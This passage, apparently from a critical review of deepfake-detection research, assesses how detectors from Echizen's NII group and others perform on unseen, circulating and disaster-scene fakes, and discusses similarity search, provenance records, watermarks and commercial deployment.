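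The experiment also does not show where those points came from. The classifiers were trained further on the restyled pictures, but Le and colleagues do not report how they would have done after the same amount of further training on clean pictures, or on pictures with generic blur and noise. The challenge set has nearly 118,000 faces, so chance in the choice of test faces is unlikely to account for two points, but training the same network twice can also give different results. A cleaner test would have used half the challenge pictures for CycleGAN and the other half to test the classifiers.

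The best argument for their approach is that defenders often have unlabelled samples. A social network that notices an unfamiliar kind of picture can collect thousands of examples long before anyone knows which are fake. Adapting a detector to such a collection is a realistic task, though "unseen" is the wrong word for it.

Later work supports this argument. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *When Deepfakes Look Real*, trained a detector on labelled faces from FaceForensics++ and about 18,000 unlabelled faces from five other collections, then tested it on separate images from those five. Its average AUC was 0.938, against 0.896 for the best rival, which had trained only on the labelled faces. (AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real face, so guessing gives 0.5.) Adding unlabelled faces does not always help. When Yang and colleagues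 had that rival label the new faces and train on its more confident answers, its AUC fell slightly, to between 0.883 and 0.894.

Echizen's group has since concentrated on adding labelled examples. Furuhashi, Yamagishi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Active Data Selection Strategies for Continuous Training in Deepfake Detection*, began with a detector trained on ForgeryNet, a collection with 15 forging methods. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where it misses fakes as often as it flags real faces as fake, was 2.1 per cent on ForgeryNet but 22.5 per cent on a test set that also included other sources. They then took 400,000 further images, half of them fake, and repeatedly added to the training data the 10,000 that the detector classified with the least certainty. They kept the old data so that the detector would still recognise earlier kinds of fake. After they used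 15 per cent of the new images, the error rate was just under 2.5 per cent.

This is a far larger improvement than CycleGAN gave, but the conditions were easier because the labels were known and the test images came from the same sources as the new training images. Having the new images mattered more than choosing them carefully, since random selection worked better in the first two rounds and continued to reduce errors after that.

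### Defences against attacks, and shortcuts

Le and colleagues did not test their strengthened classifiers against FGSM, BIM or PGD, so their experiments do not show whether the strengthening protects against these attacks. Training on ordinary perturbations may help very little. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that recognised handwritten digits, it misread 89.4 per cent of the altered images. After training with random noise, the error rate was 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the kind of noise, while after training on attacked images it was 17.9 per cent.

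Serrano and colleagues applied this second approach, called adversarial training, to their five deepfake detectors. When the training data included all three of their attacks, the average success rate of those attacks fell from 85.7 to 1.1 per cent, with almost no loss of performance on clean images. When they left one attack out of the training, it still succeeded about a third of the time. On faces from another collection, Celeb-DF, adversarial training with all three attacks raised the success rate from 53 to 59 per cent. The researchers count every misjudged image as a success for the attacker, so these last two figures include faces that the detectors would have got wrong even without an attack.

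A larger pre-trained network can raise ordinary accuracy. *Generation and detection of fake media*, Echizen's project report for the 2024 fiscal year, gives an average of 96 per cent across more than ten datasets for a detector based on the image network DINOv2, against 93 per cent for one based on EVA-CLIP. These averages do not separate results on familiar fakes from results on new ones, and the group's next project found a reason to be careful with such scores.

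For that project, described in a report for the 2025 fiscal year, the group trained a small EfficientNet on Celeb-DF and examined what its classifications depended on. The network was right 95.2 per cent of the time on familiar data but 52.3 per cent on Google's DFD collection. Echizen, in *SYNTHETIQ TEXT*, attributes the drop to shortcut learning, in which a network uses clues that happen to go with the right answer in its training data. This network relied on compression and other traces of the dataset instead of signs of forgery. The analysis also found that a person's race was indirectly linked to the classification, through the dataset the picture came from.

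## Later tests on real and unseen fakes, and the group's detector in use

The chapter's experiments used forgeries from a single pipeline, so they could not show how well detectors work on fakes from other pipelines. Other researchers have since tested this by collecting fakes already in circulation and by generating new ones.

### Fakes in circulation

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. Most items came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service where journalists, and later the public, could submit suspicious media. In 2024, users had flagged every item as possibly made or altered with AI.

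Seven people labelled the collection. They searched for the original source, read fact-checkers' articles and looked for signs such as lip movements that did not match the speech. They left out any item they could not classify. When the team leader rechecked a sample of the images, 9 per cent of the labels differed, in every case over whether to call the image "unknown".

People mostly submitted things they could not judge themselves. Obvious fakes are therefore probably rare in the collection, and fakes that nobody suspected are missing. The genuine items are unusual too, because each one made somebody suspicious. The scores measure performance on doubtful cases, and a detector would probably do better on everything posted to a social network.

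For each medium, the researchers ran three published detectors as their developers had released them, then compared the results with commercial products.

| Medium | Published detectors, average AUC on their original tests | Same detectors, average AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best commercial detector, AUC | Best commercial detector, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 78% |
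| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images, though their own video results give a fall of about 41 per cent. Some press reports wrongly describe these figures as falls in accuracy. The image detectors lost more than nine-tenths of their advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5.

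The best commercial image detector was right about 99 per cent of the images it flagged as fake, but it missed 29 per cent of the fakes. The high audio score is less trustworthy because the labellers sometimes relied partly on commercial detectors to decide whether a recording was fake.

Further training on 60 per cent of the collection raised the best video detector's AUC to 0.82 on the remaining 40 per cent, from 0.63 on the whole collection, so much of the original loss came from unfamiliar material. Before the extra training, the video detectors were 21 per cent less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models. Afterwards, that gap was 5 per cent. On videos that mixed real and fake faces, the gap shrank from 31 per cent to 17. This difficulty persisted after training on up-to-date fakes, which is good evidence for the 2022 chapter's concern about scenes with several people.

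For still images, the researchers found no significant effect of crowds, but the accuracy of detectors that are already close to guessing can't fall much further. The scores also exclude files that a detector could not process, for example because it found no face, so they omit the same kind of failure that MesoNet's hand-cleaned test set did.

### Fresh fakes from two popular programs

Pirogov and Artemev, who both work for the identity-verification company Sumsub, made more than 500,000 face-swapped images for *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025). They used SimSwap, from 2020, and Inswapper, which many face-swapping apps rely on. SimSwap is older than the 2022 chapter, so the images represent generators outside the detectors' training data more than the latest technology. The source photographs came from three public face collections: Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), CelebA-HQ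 and FairFace.

As with OpenForensics, these fakes had never circulated, but the researchers could change one condition at a time. The table gives the AUC of six freely available detectors over all three collections. The last three columns show the results for SimSwap fakes that the researchers had shrunk to 128 pixels, compressed as JPEGs, or run through GPEN, a program that sharpens and smooths faces.

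| Detector | SimSwap | Inswapper | SimSwap, shrunk | SimSwap, JPEG | SimSwap, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet (FaceForensics++) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| MAT | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| M2TR | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| RECCE | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| CADDM | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| SBI | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

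SBI did best on unaltered SimSwap fakes. Its developers trained it on real faces blended with altered versions of themselves, without using existing deepfakes, so it learned to detect seams and mismatched colours in general. Shrinking the images seems to destroy those traces, and SBI rated the fakes as more genuine than the real photographs on the shrunken images.

These perturbation results need some care, because Pirogov and Artemev appear to have altered only the fakes, whereas social networks also compress genuine pictures. A detector that reacts to compression would score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to forgery. This may be why XceptionNet and MAT scored higher on shrunken fakes than on the original fakes.

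MAT's performance varied greatly with the choice of photographs. Its AUC on SimSwap fakes was 0.99 for LFW and 0.49 for CelebA-HQ. On FairFace its AUC was 0.90, but its accuracy was only 50.3 per cent. It usually gave fakes higher scores than real faces, but almost all the scores fell on the same side of the standard cut-off. Anyone using such a detector would first need labelled examples of their own material to choose a better cut-off.

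### Disasters instead of faces

Le and colleagues predicted in 2022 that deepfakes would spread from faces to any kind of visual content. Deepfake-Eval-2024 can't be used to test detectors on most such fakes, because its makers removed images and videos without realistic faces. Such fakes are already circulating. BCI's *The Rise of False Information* (2026) describes AI-generated images and videos that circulated after that summer's Kumamoto earthquake, alongside false emergency reports and invented rescues. In September, the Japan Fact-check Center's bulletin *災害や事件の際のディープフェイク？* (2026) covered AI-made pictures and videos, including ones of a debris flow in Nepal and a bear eating bread dumped on a Japanese road.

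Le and Echizen returned to the subject with ten co-authors in *Forged Calamity* (Phan, Tran and colleagues, 2026). They combined 6,000 real photographs of fires, earthquakes, floods and thunderstorms with 24,000 generated ones. One program produced detailed descriptions of disaster scenes, a language model condensed them into prompts, and four diffusion models turned the prompts into pictures.

The researchers trained six general-purpose image classifiers on 1,500 real earthquake photographs and 1,500 earthquake images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then tested the classifiers with a different generator, a different disaster or both. Averaging the classifiers' results for each condition gives the following percentages of correct answers.

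| Classifier | Fakes: new generator, same disaster | Fakes: same generator, new disaster | Fakes: both new | Real photographs of new disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 31 | 47 | 3 | 100 |
| Swin | 78 | 77 | 29 | 99 |
| ViT | 81 | 97 | 70 | 83 |
| SigLIPv2 | 76 | 84 | 45 | 94 |
| DINOv2 | 91 | 65 | 30 | 96 |
| ResNet152 | 59 | 56 | 18 | 96 |
| Average | 69 | 71 | 33 | 95 |

The classifiers still caught about 70 per cent of fakes when either the generator or the subject was new, but only a third when both were. DINOv2 did well on new generators and poorly on new disasters, while ViT did the opposite.

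Most of the errors were fakes labelled as real. Phan and colleagues summarise the losses as "up to 50%", which understates the loss on fakes. ConvNeXt caught 3 per cent of them when both conditions were new. The summary figure may come from the fact that a classifier that called every picture real would still be right half the time on an equal mix of real and fake. For ConvNeXt on thunderstorm pictures from two generators, the paper's text gives 98.1 and 49.7 per cent, but its results table gives 9.8 and 0.

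Some specialised detectors did much better without any training on the new dataset. One of them, ADOF, caught more than 95 per cent of the fakes in 15 of the 16 combinations of disaster and generator, but it also flagged between 15 and 22 per cent of the real photographs. If 100 of 10,000 disaster pictures were fake, ADOF would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 1,800 genuine ones, so only one flagged picture in twenty would be fake. During an earthquake, the wrongly flagged pictures might include some from people asking for help.

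Training ADOF on the earthquake pictures reduced these false alarms to between 3 and 7 per cent on the other disasters, but its detection rate for fire pictures made with Stable Diffusion XL fell from 99 to 25 per cent.

*Forged Calamity* is still a laboratory collection. Its generators date from 2022 to 2024, and its fakes had not passed through any social network. It also does not include partial edits, such as a real street with a fake fire added.

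### Showing the original

The chapter also proposed that a detector should show the original image along with its verdict, finding it by similarity search in a large database. A network converts every stored picture into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. The program converts the suspect picture the same way and retrieves the pictures whose lists are closest.

Suppose a news agency photographs a minister shaking hands with a local builder, and a forger replaces the builder's face with that of a convicted fraudster. The room, clothes and handshake remain the same, so the agency's photograph should appear near the top of the results. A reader can then compare the two and see what changed. The method does not depend on which generator the forger used, so it avoids the problem that made the detectors above fail. It requires the original to be in the database, with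 a date or source that readers trust. Without that date or source, the forger could claim that the agency's version was the fake.

If someone generates a picture of a flooded street from a written prompt, a search can't find the original because there isn't one. It will return pictures of real floods in other towns, which don't show whether this one is fake. Searching for a genuine photograph taken ten minutes ago would give the same kind of result. The chapter's proposal therefore becomes less useful as its forecast comes true, because fewer fakes will start from an existing picture.

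Similarity search can also catch genuine footage presented with a false date, a use that the chapter's focus on forgery obscures. In August 2026, on a day of heavy rain, a video of a manhole cover blowing off in Shinjuku drew more than 2.3 million views. Nezu (2026), in *豪雨で新宿のマンホールが吹き飛んだ?*, traced it to a storm two years earlier. Even a perfect deepfake detector would have labelled the video genuine, and only finding the earlier footage could expose the false date.

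A different kind of reference can help when a fake shows a known person. Croitoru, Hîji and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Media Generation and Detection in the Generative AI Era*, recommend giving the detector a verified recording or picture of that person along with the suspect one. The detector compares the person and doesn't need the original scene, so this could work on a wholly generated video of a politician, but it wouldn't help with the flooded street.

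### Preparing pictures in advance

Echizen's group has also developed Cyber Vaccine, which prepares an image in advance so that the original face can be recovered after a forger changes it. For the minister's photograph, this could replace the database, because the evidence would be in the picture itself. But the photographer would have to treat the picture before publishing it, and the method can't help with older photographs or with scenes that never existed.

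Provenance records also require preparation, but they store information about a picture instead of a way to restore it. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. People first hoped these records would expose fakes, but 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, describes a shift towards using them to prove that real footage is real. This works better than similarity search for the flooded street, because a photographer on the spot could supply a record and the forger could not supply a genuine camera record for the same scene. A missing record proves little, since most honest pictures have none. An intact record doesn't prove that the caption is true, and Yokota (2026), in *Can Verified Provenance Establish That a Disaster Photograph Is True?*, treats checking the context as a separate task.

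To watermark generated images, the company behind a generator hides a signal in every picture the generator produces, and a companion program checks pictures for that signal. Before the 2026 election for governor of Okinawa, someone circulated an image that looked like a campaign poster for the candidate Genta Koja. Kiyama (2026), in *古謝げんた氏「国益にかなう沖縄をつくる」?*, found that it carried SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-made content, and the campaign denied making it. A watermark can identify a wholly generated picture without an original to compare it with, but not if the signal is lost or the forger chooses a generator that doesn't add one.

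*SYNTHETIQ X* describes the research platform planned in NII's current project. The platform is meant to determine whether AI made a piece of media, reconstruct how it was generated, and stop people from collecting or altering media without consent.

### SYNTHETIQ VISION in use

The group's detector for practical use, SYNTHETIQ VISION, was developed from MesoNet and its successors. A customer uploads a video to a server and downloads a copy marked with the results, without having to run the neural networks directly. In January 2023, the internet company CyberAgent adopted it for a service that creates digital doubles of celebrities, to detect videos that misused its clients' faces (NII, *AIが生成したフェイク顔映像を自動判定するプログラム「SYNTHETIQ VISION」をタレントのDeepfake映像検知に採用*, 2023). NII described this as the first use of such a detector in a commercial service in Japan. NII also said that training on many levels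 of quality, the approach that worked best in the chapter's defence experiment, made the detector reliable to "a certain degree" on compressed video, but the announcement gives no accuracy figure.

Other companies took licences that year, according to JST's *First Practical Application of Deep Fake Video Detection Technology in Japan* (2025). NII also joined a publicly funded project to build a platform against disinformation. Fujitsu leads the nine organisations involved. Jiji Press' *1 Year On* reported in December 2024 that they aimed to have a system by the end of March 2026. JStories' *As deepfake scams spread, a Japanese institute builds detectors to catch them* (2026) reports that NII and NEC supply the detection, that a prototype was ready by mid-2025, and that fact-checkers and government offices are the first to try it.

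In *その顔画像は偽物？*, a 2025 NII poster about the system, 安田, 古橋 and colleagues report an accuracy of over 90 per cent on their own evaluation data. They add that the system can judge people who were not in the training data, but only from images of faces. The poster does not describe the generators, the compression or the share of real faces in the evaluation data, so the figure is hard to compare with the 82 per cent that the best commercial image detector reached on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Echizen found shortcut learning in a smaller network, which is a good reason not to assume that the system would be as accurate on other data.

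In June 2026 NII extended the system to AI-made images of floods, fires and collapsed buildings, according to JStories, which could not determine how the change affected accuracy. Results from *Forged Calamity*, published the same month, suggest that the new function should be tested on disasters and generators that were both absent from training. JStories also reports that NII's researchers expect detectors trained on thousands of generators to catch fakes from unfamiliar ones. *Forged Calamity* doesn't refute this, since its classifiers were trained on only one generator.

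CyberAgent's adoption and the later licences show that companies found the software useful enough to install, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it is right. A customer notices a false alarm when a client complains about a blocked video, but a missed fake passes as genuine and may never be discovered. CyberAgent also has an easier task than a newsroom, because it knows whose faces it is protecting and can ask those people whether a video is real. The trials with fact-checkers could be more informative if the project keeps every verdict the software gives, including "real", and compares it with what the fact-checkers later establish.
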